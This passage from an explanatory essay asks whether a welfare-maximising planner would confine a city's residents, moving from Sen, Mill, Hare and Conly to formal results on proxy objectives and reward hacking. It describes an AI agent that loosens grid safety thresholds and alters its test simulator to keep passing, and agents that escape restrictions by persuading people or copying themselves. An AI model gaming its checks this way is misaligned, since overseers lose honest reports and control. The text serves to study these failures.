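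A planner therefore cannot guarantee liberty just by replacing the sum of welfare with a gentler welfarist rule. The economist Suzumura, who worked on this problem, describes it as a conflict between a weak form of welfarism and rights that are not based on welfare. A stay-at-home order is still unlikely, because residents would rarely all prefer one.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could give up their rights when it suits them. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Geist 2009) explains how this would work. If both men insist on deciding for themselves, Lewd reads the book, which is Prude's worst outcome. Prude does better by waiving his right and reading it himself, and Lewd prefers this too. But this defends liberty only if Prude makes the decision. A planner who forces him to read the book because he would be better off has overridden his right.

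Another reply is to ignore nosy preferences. Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd would then not count, and the conflict would disappear. But Geist points out that Prude may be worried about how Lewd will behave after reading it. Likewise, someone who wants the neighbours kept indoors may be a busybody or may be afraid of catching a disease, and a planner can't tell which from the preference alone. Excluding these preferences also means giving up a rule based only on what people prefer, regardless of their reasons.

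Pedro Schwartz, a former student of Sen's, argues in an essay for Econlib that property and contracts can break the circle. If Lewd owns the only copy, he can sell it to Prude for a good price and Prude can lock it away, which leaves both better off. The sale works because it adds a payment, an option that the original example did not include. It also requires someone to own the book before they bargain. If residents similarly owned their freedom to go out, the council would have to buy it from them, and anyone who valued an evening walk more than the council's offer could refuse.

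A more technical criticism is that Sen's condition misdescribes liberty. In a case that Geist takes from Gaertner and colleagues (1992), two people each choose between a white shirt and a blue one without knowing what the other will wear. In the pairs below, the first colour is the first person's shirt:

- The first person prefers white–white, then blue–blue, then blue–white, then white–blue.
- The second person prefers blue–white, then white–blue, then white–white, then blue–blue.

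Suppose both people avoid the choice that could lead to their worst outcome, so the first chooses blue and the second white. But the first person would have preferred white–white, which differs from the result only in the colour of their own shirt. Under Sen's condition, society should not have ended up with blue–white, even though both people chose their own shirts and nobody interfered.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) accepts part of this criticism. He distinguishes the opportunity aspect of liberty, which is getting what we would choose in our private lives, from its process aspect, which is being in charge of the choice, and thinks both matter. A system that correctly predicted where each resident wanted to go and took them there without asking would respect only the opportunity aspect.

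Nozick answered the paradox differently. He thought that people exercise their rights first, which settles some facts about the world, and that society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. Prude and Lewd would each choose their own reading, and no social ranking could reverse their decisions. Ungureanu argues that Sen's framework cannot represent side constraints, and that Nozick's answer is inconsistent with his own theory of rights.

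Sen's own solution is to let liberty and unanimous preference limit each other. In his view, better comparisons of welfare would not resolve the conflict, because a person's claim to decide about their private life does not depend on how strongly others feel about it. Society has to judge which claim takes priority in a given case, considering the trade-offs that the people involved would endorse. A system that receives only a welfare score has no information about those trade-offs.

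### Whether a better measure would protect free movement

Sen has also proposed measuring how well off people are by their **capabilities**, the real opportunities they have to live in ways they have reason to value. Suppose two women spend a week at home, one because she is enjoying a long novel and the other because the police have locked her in. Records of their activities might be identical, but the second woman has far fewer capabilities. The approach also improves on measures of income, because people differ in what they can do with the same money. A wheelchair user in a city full of stairs can reach fewer places than a neighbour with the same salary.

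Sen prefers capabilities partly because people's reports can hide what they lack. In a survey of Bengal in 1944, just after a famine, widows hardly ever reported indifferent health, while widowers complained about it a great deal. Sen also found that the Indian states with the worst schools and health care typically reported the least illness, and that Kerala, which had some of the best, reported the most. A system that relied on such answers could treat deprivation as good for people.

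The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach into a list of ten central capabilities in *Women and Human Development* (2000). The list includes bodily integrity, which covers the ability to move freely from place to place as well as security against assault. She thinks a decent society owes everyone at least a threshold level of each capability, and that a large amount of one cannot make up for the lack of another. On her view, a council could not justify confinement by better health alone.

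Nussbaum's list of capabilities also includes life and bodily health. In a severe epidemic, a government may be unable to keep everyone above every threshold, and Nussbaum regards such cases as tragic because every available choice wrongs someone. The list protects movement mainly through its thresholds, since a planner told to maximise capabilities could argue for confinement on the grounds that a person who dies at thirty loses all the opportunities of later life.

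Many welfarists would reply that we don't need to look beyond welfare to account for the value of liberty. Confinement is unpleasant, and most people's plans involve going somewhere, so a full measure of welfare would already include that value. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks welfarists must be indifferent to freedom, but a poor defence of maximising life-years or QALYs, because it implies that a measure that leaves out liberty is not a full measure of welfare.

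Liberty can also enter a measure in two ways. If it counts only because confinement makes people unhappy, it offers no protection to people who have stopped minding. If it counts in its own right, somebody has to decide how much. Suppose the total is

total = W + λF

where W is all other welfare, F is the amount of free movement, and λ (lambda) is the weight on each unit of it. A restriction raises the total whenever the gain in W is greater than λ times the loss of F. A larger λ rules out more restrictions but, like a finite penalty for violating rights, it gives way to a big enough gain. Welfarists may think this is correct, because they would accept confinement to prevent a terrible plague. Their critics can agree about the plague and still doubt that anyone should hold λ fixed and let a machine act on it without limit.

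### Mill's case that liberty increases welfare

Restrictions might lower total welfare even on a measure that left liberty out. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. He defended this principle by its effects on human welfare in the broadest sense, rather than by appeal to an abstract right to liberty.

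One of his arguments is that people care more about their own lives than officials do, and know far more about them. Officials have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. For example, a woman deciding whether to drive through a storm knows that her father is dying across town, a fact missing from the council's traffic model.

Mill also thought that people develop by making choices. Someone who always follows custom or orders gets no practice in judging and deciding. When people try different ways of living, others can learn from the results. A city that kept its residents indoors would lose these benefits slowly, and the loss would not show up in a count of this year's deaths.

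Mill's example of restricting movement is an unsafe bridge. If an official sees a man about to cross it and has no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if there is only a risk that the bridge will fail, and the man is a competent adult who can understand the warning, Mill would warn him and let him decide. The man can judge better than the official whether crossing is worth the risk to him, even if the official knows more about the bridge.

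As Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021) notes, Mill's *On Liberty* defends freedom of thought, expression and association and the freedom to decide how to live. Mill thought the case for economic liberty was separate, so the essay applies more directly to a ban on evening walks than to an order closing shops.

In *Welfarism* (1981), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng replied to Sen with a welfarist defence of liberty. He argued that people derive the principle of protecting personal liberty from concern for long-term welfare, and that they should keep to it because doing so consistently prevents harm. If Mill and Ng are right about the facts, a planner that understood the long-run effects would leave people free in most cases.

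Mill's argument from knowledge would make the argument for restriction fail in ordinary circumstances, but it leaves liberty dependent on the planner knowing less than the people it restricts. It would no longer apply if the planner could predict accidents more accurately than any driver, and knew about the dying father and how much the visit would mean. Mill excluded children from his principle because they cannot yet judge well for themselves, and a sufficiently superior planner might regard adults in the same way.

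The argument from personal development would remain, but it is less specific. On this argument, people need to make some important choices, and a planner might offer plenty of those indoors. A defender of free movement would have to add that certain choices belong to the person even when someone else would make them better. Mill often writes as if he believes this, but it is hard to derive from utility alone.

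### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare offered utilitarians another way to protect liberty. He distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises and not imprisoning innocent people. At the critical level, we use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to decide what to do when they conflict.

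Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thinking because people are bad at calculating consequences. They lack time and information, and they easily convince themselves that what suits them is best for everyone. A sheriff who thinks that executing an innocent man would save lives is probably wrong, or swayed by fear of the mob. Sheriffs who firmly refuse to execute innocent people are likely to do more good over their careers than sheriffs who calculate each time. The same reasoning supports a firm principle against confining people who have done nothing wrong.

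To explain the critical level, Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. The archangel would need no simple principles, because it could work out the best action in every case. At the other extreme, he imagined a person who could only follow intuitions. Real people fall between the two and have to use both intuition and critical thinking.

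A planner that really was an archangel would therefore not need the principle against confinement. If locking up a few hundred residents produced the best outcome, then under Hare's theory it should lock them up. People who find that conclusion unacceptable disagree with utilitarianism in a way that Hare's distinction cannot settle.

However, the council that installs the planner lacks an archangel's judgement. It must decide whether to give the planner the power to confine people, and it may be unable to tell a planner with superhuman judgement from one that is confidently mistaken. By Hare's own reasoning, the council should follow a simple principle about how much power to hand over. Residents would also live differently if they knew the planner could lock them up whenever its calculation changed. These are good utilitarian reasons to limit even an excellent planner, but they weaken as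 the council becomes better able to check the planner's judgement.

### Whether the system would find and impose the best-scoring policy

The argument also depends on the system searching until it finds the highest total. Most people and institutions do not behave like this. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon used the word **satisficing** for accepting the first option that is good enough. A council that wanted to cut road deaths by a quarter might try lower speed limits, reach its target and stop.

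Noahpinion makes the related point that, in practice, we apply utilitarianism only in cases where its stranger implications do not come up. A maximiser would have no reason to limit itself to those cases.

Satisficing makes an extreme policy less likely without ruling it out. If the order to stay indoors is the first policy the system considers, and it meets the target, the system may adopt it. If the council asks for a larger reduction in deaths than ordinary measures could achieve, only extreme policies will meet the target.

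A system might also find the best-scoring policy and be unable to carry it out. A strict curfew needs police and courts to enforce it, and residents who hate it may hide illnesses, hold secret gatherings or vote out the council. A competent planner would include these effects in its forecast. It might then find that a popular request to avoid unnecessary journeys saves more lives than an order that half the city ignores.

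The difficulty of enforcement is probably the main reason to doubt that a present-day government would gain from very severe restrictions. A more powerful system could overcome this practical obstacle, perhaps by cancelling trains or disabling cars without arresting anyone. Williamson's humanoids had no trouble with enforcement because they could supervise everyone all the time. If people are protected from confinement only because it is hard to enforce, they become less safe as enforcement gets easier.

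### Coercion that many people accept

A person can favour restricting people for their own good without being confused about welfare. The American philosopher Sarah Conly defends such restrictions in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people often fail to get what they themselves want because they discount the future, underestimate risks and give in to temptation. She thinks the state should sometimes forbid harmful choices, since information and gentle encouragement are not always enough, and she would ban cigarettes.

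Conly's paternalism is about means. She argues that the state should help people reach their own long-term goals, but not tell them what those goals ought to be. Most smokers, for example, want to live long and healthy lives, and many have tried to stop. Conly also requires that a law be effective, that its benefits outweigh its costs, and that no more efficient method be available.

A permanent stay-at-home order would fail these tests for most people. Seeing friends, working and travelling are among the things they want a long life for, so the order would defeat their goals. A cigarette ban, by contrast, leaves a former smoker free to pursue nearly everything else.

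But Conly's theory allows the state to override liberty. It protects liberty only if the state correctly understands people's goals and accounts for the harms of interfering with them. A planner that knows only how many people die could not apply her first test, because a death count contains no information about what people want to live for. Her theory therefore doesn't support coercion by a maximiser with so little information, though it supports some coercion by a government that understands people's goals and the harms of interfering.

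Quarantine has a different justification. Someone with a dangerous infection may harm other people by going out, so even Mill's principle allows society to stop them. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of movement, also permits restrictions that are set out in law and necessary to protect public health, among other aims.

Even a justified quarantine can become extreme for the person confined. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without feeling ill. The authorities isolated her in 1907 and released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking. She went back to it, and after another outbreak in 1915 they confined her until her death in 1938. She had infected many people, some of whom died, so the danger was real. But her isolation, which lasted about 26 years in total, is much harder to defend than a fortnight indoors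 for someone with a fever.

Seat-belt laws are mainly paternalistic, though an unbelted passenger can also injure others in a crash. They are easy to accept because drivers lose only a few seconds and some comfort, and can still go anywhere at any time. Many people who forget their belts would also agree that they would rather survive a crash.

Several differences between these laws and an extreme policy are matters of degree, such as how much people lose and for how long. They also differ in how far the reasoning goes. A legislature may require seat belts because they save lives. It may still refuse to ban cars, even though a ban could save more lives, because people want to get to work and visit their families. A system that measured only road deaths would treat the ban as the next improvement after seat belts.

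## What happens when the objective leaves something out

The harm a system does by ignoring the value of movement depends on the benefits and drawbacks of each further restriction. A small model of a city, with invented figures, shows how.

Let m be the share of normal movement that the city permits, from 0 (everyone stays at home) to 1 (no restrictions). Crashes and infections cost the city 8,000m² life-years a year. The loss depends on the square of m because most of these deaths need two people to meet, and if everyone goes out half as often, any two people meet about a quarter as often. The residents value movement at 12,000m life-years, meaning that between them they would give up that much life to keep it. So

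true welfare = 12,000m − 8,000m²

The council's proxy contains only the losses.

| Permitted movement (m) | Life-years lost | Value of movement | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.75 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy improves with each row of the table. Each quarter of movement that the council takes away is a loss to residents equal to 3,000 life-years, but the number of life-years saved shrinks each time. The first quarter saves 3,500, so mild optimisation of the proxy leaves residents better off by 500. The second saves 2,500, which cancels that gain. The last saves only 500, and by then the proxy is fully optimised and residents have nothing they value.

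A cautious council might test the proxy before relying on it. It could cut movement to 0.9 and find that residents' welfare rose to 4,320, then cut it to 0.8 and find that welfare rose again, to 4,480. Both trials would provide real evidence that fewer deaths go with better lives, but neither would show that the relationship reverses at 0.75.

Even the best policy in the table takes away a quarter of the residents' movement, so the objection from rights would still apply if the council's measure left nothing out.

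### Giving movement too little weight

Suppose the council notices the omission and adds movement to the proxy, but values it at 4,000m instead of 12,000m. The system now maximises 4,000m − 8,000m², which is highest at m = 0.25. True welfare there is 2,500, which is much better than 0 but still worse than having no policy.

More generally, if the council credits movement at c per unit, the system picks m = c/16,000, up to the limit of 1. At c = 8,000, two-thirds of the true value, it picks 0.5 and the residents are exactly as well off as they were without restrictions. Any lower credit makes them worse off. Too high a credit does little damage here, because at worst the system leaves everyone free, which is 500 worse than the best policy. A council unsure of the right figure should therefore guess high.

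The system's choice changes gradually with c only because losses rise faster than movement. Suppose instead that the deaths come from people slipping on ice, so that each trip carries the same risk no matter how many other people are out, and the losses are 8,000m. The proxy becomes (c − 8,000)m. If c is 8,001, the system permits all movement, and if c is 7,999, it permits none. This is a **corner solution**, a best choice at the edge of the allowed range. True welfare is now 4,000m, so this small drop in c reduces it from 4,000 to 0.

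Full movement is also a corner solution, and in this version it is the right one. But when losses are linear, the council can undervalue movement by almost a third and do no harm, while a slightly larger error would switch the policy from full movement to shutting the city. Because the smaller errors have no effect, the council gets no warning that it is close to that point.

Listing everything that people care about is therefore not enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) identifies conditions under which a proxy that includes every attribute still leads to catastrophe because it gets the trade-offs between them wrong. The result depends heavily on the shape of the feasible region (the set of possible outcomes), as it does when the city's losses change from curved to straight. Such a proxy does steer towards the Pareto frontier, where nothing can improve unless something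 else gets worse. But a total lockdown is on the frontier too, because the residents cannot have more movement without more deaths.

A small misplaced reward can also produce an extreme policy. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a valuable goal through a stepping stone that is worth nothing in itself. Reaching the goal gives a large reward but sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a very long time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the goal gives 100 once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If the designer mistakenly awards 5 per step for being at the stepping stone, the agent gets far more reward by staying there for ever. A council could make the same mistake by giving a few points for every hour of clear roads because clear roads help ambulances.

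### Why an omitted attribute falls to its minimum

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system that optimises only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* quotes this claim and notes that it is not immediately obvious. The claim is likely to be true when a system pushes some quantity to values that would not otherwise occur, but less likely when the system only has to reach a plausible value. If the council had asked for losses of 4,500 life-years rather than the lowest possible losses, the system could have stopped at m = 0.75.

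Not every omitted variable changes. A system that minimised deaths would have no reason to repaint the buses, even though the death count ignores their colour. It would cut movement to the minimum because any movement keeps the death count higher than it could be.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built this conflict into a general model. They describe the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. A robot, their word for any AI agent, receives a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The robot changes the world gradually, within the resource limit, and in the long run it raises the proxy to its maximum, or indefinitely if it has no maximum.

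Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Suppose the attributes are safety and movement, and the proxy includes only safety. If movement were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase safety. The proxy would go up, so the process could not have finished. The same reasoning applies to any number of omitted attributes.

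Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and say that the final state need not be bad. If the law guaranteed everyone six hours a day outdoors, time outdoors could not fall below that, and the residents might accept it. Their second theorem concerns when the outcome must be bad. For any level of welfare, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually push welfare to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

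The theorem assumes that, for every level of welfare, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. This means roughly that the set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction, so changing the world too much in any one direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

It matters how low the floor on movement is set. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot can keep transferring resources from movement to safety. The first unit of extra safety is worth 8 points to the residents, and each further unit is worth half as much as the one before. The first unit of lost movement takes away 1 point, and each further unit takes away twice as much as the one before. The residents are 9 points better off after two transfers, back where they started after four, 15.5 points worse off after five, and more than 1,000 points worse off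 after ten. A floor that stopped the transfers at four would prevent any net loss. Without a floor, the loss grows without limit while the proxy keeps rising.

The proof of the second theorem extends the reasoning of the first. A state is acceptable if it is possible and its welfare is at least the chosen level. Because the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. Taking a little from an omitted attribute of that state and adding a little to an included one produces a new state, which is possible if the floor is low enough. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so it cannot be acceptable. A robot that steadily raises the proxy to its maximum must eventually pass the best acceptable score, and from then on welfare stays below the chosen level.

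The condition is both necessary and sufficient. For cases where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that the robot can raise to its limit while welfare keeps returning to the chosen level or above. They also show that, given some technical requirements, the condition holds if each attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of resources spent on it adds less welfare than the last, and the gain shrinks towards zero. Many things people value seem to have diminishing returns; the tenth safety barrier on a street, for example, probably adds less than the first.

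Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. In their plot, true utility rises at first as the system optimizes the proxy, then levels off and falls below its starting point.

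The best allocation gives 5 to each attribute, for a total of 20. The allocation that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.1 to each of those and nothing to the others, for a total of about 14.1. Utility cannot fall without limit in this example, because the square of a negative amount is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. That would break the model's rule that cost rises only when an attribute increases. The example therefore illustrates how gains turn into losses, but not the unlimited loss in the theorem. The loss is also limited in the city example, because neither movement nor welfare can fall below 0.

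In a real city, I would first doubt the assumption that taking away an omitted attribute always frees something for the included ones. People also need to move to stay alive, because they go to hospital, deliver food and exercise. Suppose confinement causes the loss of a further 2,000(1 − m)² life-years for these reasons. Total losses are then lowest at m = 0.2, so, contrary to the first theorem's prediction, the system no longer reduces movement to its minimum. But the residents' true welfare at m = 0.2 is still only 800, four-fifths less than the 4,000 they have when everyone is free to move.

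The robot also pursues a fixed proxy for as long as it takes, and no one can correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat this as a weakness of the arrangement rather than a fact about AI. They prove that people can gain if the robot leaves the omitted attributes alone or if someone updates the proxy as conditions change. Their theorems imply that welfare ends up low, but don't specify when the decline begins or how capable the robot must be to reach that point.

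### When a proxy is safe to improve

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when a system reaches the maximum of its proxy. A system may stop long before that, so a designer might also want to know whether anything can go wrong on the way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, for agents that learn from a **reward function**, the formula that scores an agent's actions and their results during training. **Reward hacking** is scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true objective.

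"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy score never lowers the expected true score. Two policies may tie on either score. The council's death count fails this test because a total lockdown leads to fewer deaths than m = 0.75 but lower welfare.

A proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but raising its score can never leave fewer rooms clean. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. In this example, omissions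 are safe as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single rewarded room.

Slightly wrong weights can also be harmless. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the owner rewards each equally, the proxy is still unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot would score higher by cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than by cleaning the kitchen alone.

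These cases are safe only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also clean a room on some days and not on others, while the owner still rewards only the attic and the bedroom. One policy is to clean only the attic, every other day, which earns an average of 0.5 a day on both the proxy and the true objective. Another is to clean the attic on four days in ten and the kitchen every day, which earns 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true objective. The two scores rank these policies in opposite orders, so the previously unhackable proxy is now hackable.

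Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Suppose the available policies include an open set, meaning that the agent can adjust some policy slightly in every direction. Then, unless the true objective scores all policies equally, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true objective does. The result covers the set of all policies that assign probabilities to actions, because that set includes an open set.

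In a given environment, a policy's expected score is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the agent takes that action there. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in which its score rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true objective differ at all, some small change in the agent's behavior raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by a more general method and extends it to errors in an agent's model of the world. Under similar conditions, a planner with a perfect objective and a slightly wrong simulation of the city can also rank two policies in the wrong order.

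Skalse and colleagues show that the designer cannot escape the problem by considering only good policies, the ones a well-trained agent would settle on. The policies whose proxy scores are within any small distance of the highest still include an open set, and so do the nearly deterministic policies.

The result is more hopeful if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, because there is then an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true objective. The proof gradually changes the true reward function into a different one and stops when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The 2026 paper adds a condition that the original theorem omitted, which is that the policies must not differ only in how much they do of a single thing. If that is their only difference, every reward function that separates them favours either more or less of that thing,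 and any two that disagree are exact opposites.

This second theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that a life-year count is safe or that anyone could find a safe proxy without already knowing the true objective.

A proxy counts as hackable if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order, so a designer can't judge from hackability alone how much to worry. In the city, moving from m = 0.75 to m = 0.749 improves the proxy and lowers true welfare by 0.008 life-years, about three days of life spread over the whole population. Moving from 0.75 to 0 also counts as hacking, but it lowers true welfare by 4,500 life-years. The definition also fails to distinguish the proxy that ignores movement from the one that credits it at 4,000m, though true welfare ends up at zero under the first and 2,500 life-years under the second.

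The definition also counts pairs of policies that pose no practical danger. A robot that learns to wash dishes could in principle have learned to solve climate change instead, which would score terribly on dishwashing and very well on human welfare. That pair of policies makes the dishwashing reward hackable, but a robot in training is very unlikely to come across it. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a rival definition, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true objective under some reference policy, is less strict.

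I read the theorem mainly as a warning that a designer cannot assume a proxy is safe just because it is a simpler version of what people want. But a designer learns very little from finding that a proxy is hackable, because almost every proxy is.

### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Skalse and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome would be. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show that it would usually be very bad if the agent were sufficiently capable. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy, and the agent learns exactly how its environment works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

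They define catastrophe by comparing performance with two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true score from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true objective. The *primordial value* is the best expected true score when a fully informed agent maximises a goal that contains no information about what people want. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two, a small margin above the primordial value.

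A random policy should do better than the skilful pursuit of a random goal, because causing great harm takes skill. Marklund and colleagues describe a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images would work hard to produce whatever scene scored highest, which might look nothing like the world we know.

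A planner that sent random proposals to a city council would also do little harm, because the council would reject nearly all of them. But if the planner already controlled the traffic lights, random signals would kill people on the first morning. Random behaviour is safe only where an agent has to be competent before it can have much effect. Marklund and colleagues assume a gap between the two baselines rather than derive it, so their model takes the safety of random behaviour as given.

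Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information the proxy must contain about the true objective if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p measures attainability. For each possible outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The largest of these chances is p. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is a and the arbitrary goal achieves b, including the margin, then

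D = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The attainability factor is there because the designer must write the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has a one in a thousand chance of being attainable, naming one good outcome is almost useless. The designer needs something like a ranked list of a thousand good outcomes, which the agent can go down until it finds one it can reach.

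In a simplified version of the proof, all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. The designer does not know which group it will be, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in most of them. Doing this reliably takes about D bits per group. Because the groups are independent, information about one does not help with another, and the total is about D/p bits.

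As an invented example, if the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal achieves 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. If the chance is one in a billion, it needs at least about 290 megabytes. Designers of AI systems routinely handle far more data than that.

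Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes and runs software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alters the simulator to keep passing. An outcome for such an agent is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that an adequate list might contain millions or billions of outcomes, which would make the list impractical to write.

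For D to reach a terabyte, though, safe outcomes must be extraordinarily rare among all conceivable ones. They may well be if an outcome can be any string of data, since nearly every such string is noise. A person can rule out noise in one sentence, but the theorem excludes this because it assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Under that assumption, learning that the residents hate being locked in on Monday would reveal nothing about whether they would hate it on Tuesday.

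Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem. They sort outcomes into known categories whose members are all equally good, so the designer has to specify only each category's value. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of attaining some outcome in a category. They argue that this generalisation is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, where either all members of a category are attainable or none are, p does not change.

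This step seems to me the weakest in the argument. Suppose a category contains ten million outcomes, each with an independent one in a million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is above 99.99 per cent, and the required information falls from millions of bits to two or three. "The residents are alive, well and free to go out" covers a vast number of possible futures, and a capable agent could surely reach some of them. The true requirement could be closer to a few bits or to billions of terabytes, depending on how broadly a proxy can describe what people want without also allowing something terrible. The theorem does not establish how broad that description can be.

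The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable. This is doubtful, because people tend to value things that resemble their present lives, such as walks, meals and visits, and a capable agent could easily leave those in place. Another assumption is that the designer writes the proxy once, knowing nothing about the environment beyond what could be inferred from the true objective. Marklund and colleagues note that designers could do better by revising the proxy as they watched the agent. They also prove that a suitably restrained agent can do better than the contemporary value even with a poor proxy.

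### From the models to real systems

The three results rest on different assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume scarcity and predict the direction in which an omitted attribute will change. Skalse and colleagues assume almost nothing about the environment, and can conclude only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Marklund and colleagues' conclusion about catastrophe applies only to an agent with complete knowledge of its environment. None of them estimates how likely a particular proxy is to cause harm, or how strongly it would have to be optimised to do so.

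Real AI systems may also not maximise a fixed score at all. Developers usually train a system on a reward function for a limited time and then release it with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues point out that such a system is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it. Some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Their paper leaves the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work.

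A model can be inaccurate and still useful if it includes the features the argument depends on. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, give the example of two people arguing about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A simple drawing could help them, but only if it shows the Moon moving. The paper then lists what a model needs to test the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Among other things, the agent must be able to dismantle or change nearly everything around it, and to get around restrictions, for example by persuading people, copying itself or using effects that its designers did not foresee. The model also cannot take concepts such as "human" and "harm" as given, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument.

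By that last standard, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model cannot explain why designers leave things out, because it starts from a complete list of attributes and removes some. The city example has the same limitation, because it relies on a formula for true welfare that no real council has.

Confinement is less extreme than extinction, but predicting it would require a model almost as detailed. The model would have to include residents who can hide, protest or vote, a council that can repeal an order, and ways of saving lives that its builders had not thought of. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all their conditions might be too complex to analyse rigorously. The alternative is to experiment, but they warn that the most informative experiments could require building the powerful systems whose safety is in doubt.

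## Why a proxy holds where it was defined and fails elsewhere

The council's trials at 90% and 80% of normal movement covered a narrow range of policies. A system that maximises the death-count proxy chooses a policy far outside that range.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy relative to a **base policy**, the ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind when they choose the proxy, such as normal human driving. A score is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true objective over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it does worse on the true objective than the base policy does.

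In the model city, minimising life-years lost easily passes the test for a proxy. Suppose that, before any restrictions, snow and public holidays leave movement at 80, 90 or 100 per cent of its usual level equally often. At those levels the city loses 5,120, 6,480 and 8,000 life-years (as annual rates), and welfare is 4,480, 4,320 and 4,000. The correlation between fewer losses and higher welfare is about 0.99. Yet minimising the losses reduces movement to 0, which lowers welfare from an average of about 4,270 to 0, so the proxy is hackable despite the high correlation.

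Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that would separate reasonable proxies from scores that were never related to the goal. Maximising the exact opposite of what people want would have terrible results, but nobody would call that score a failed proxy. They also wanted a threshold for failure. They used the performance of the base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, because a designer whose system does worse than that would have been better off without the system.

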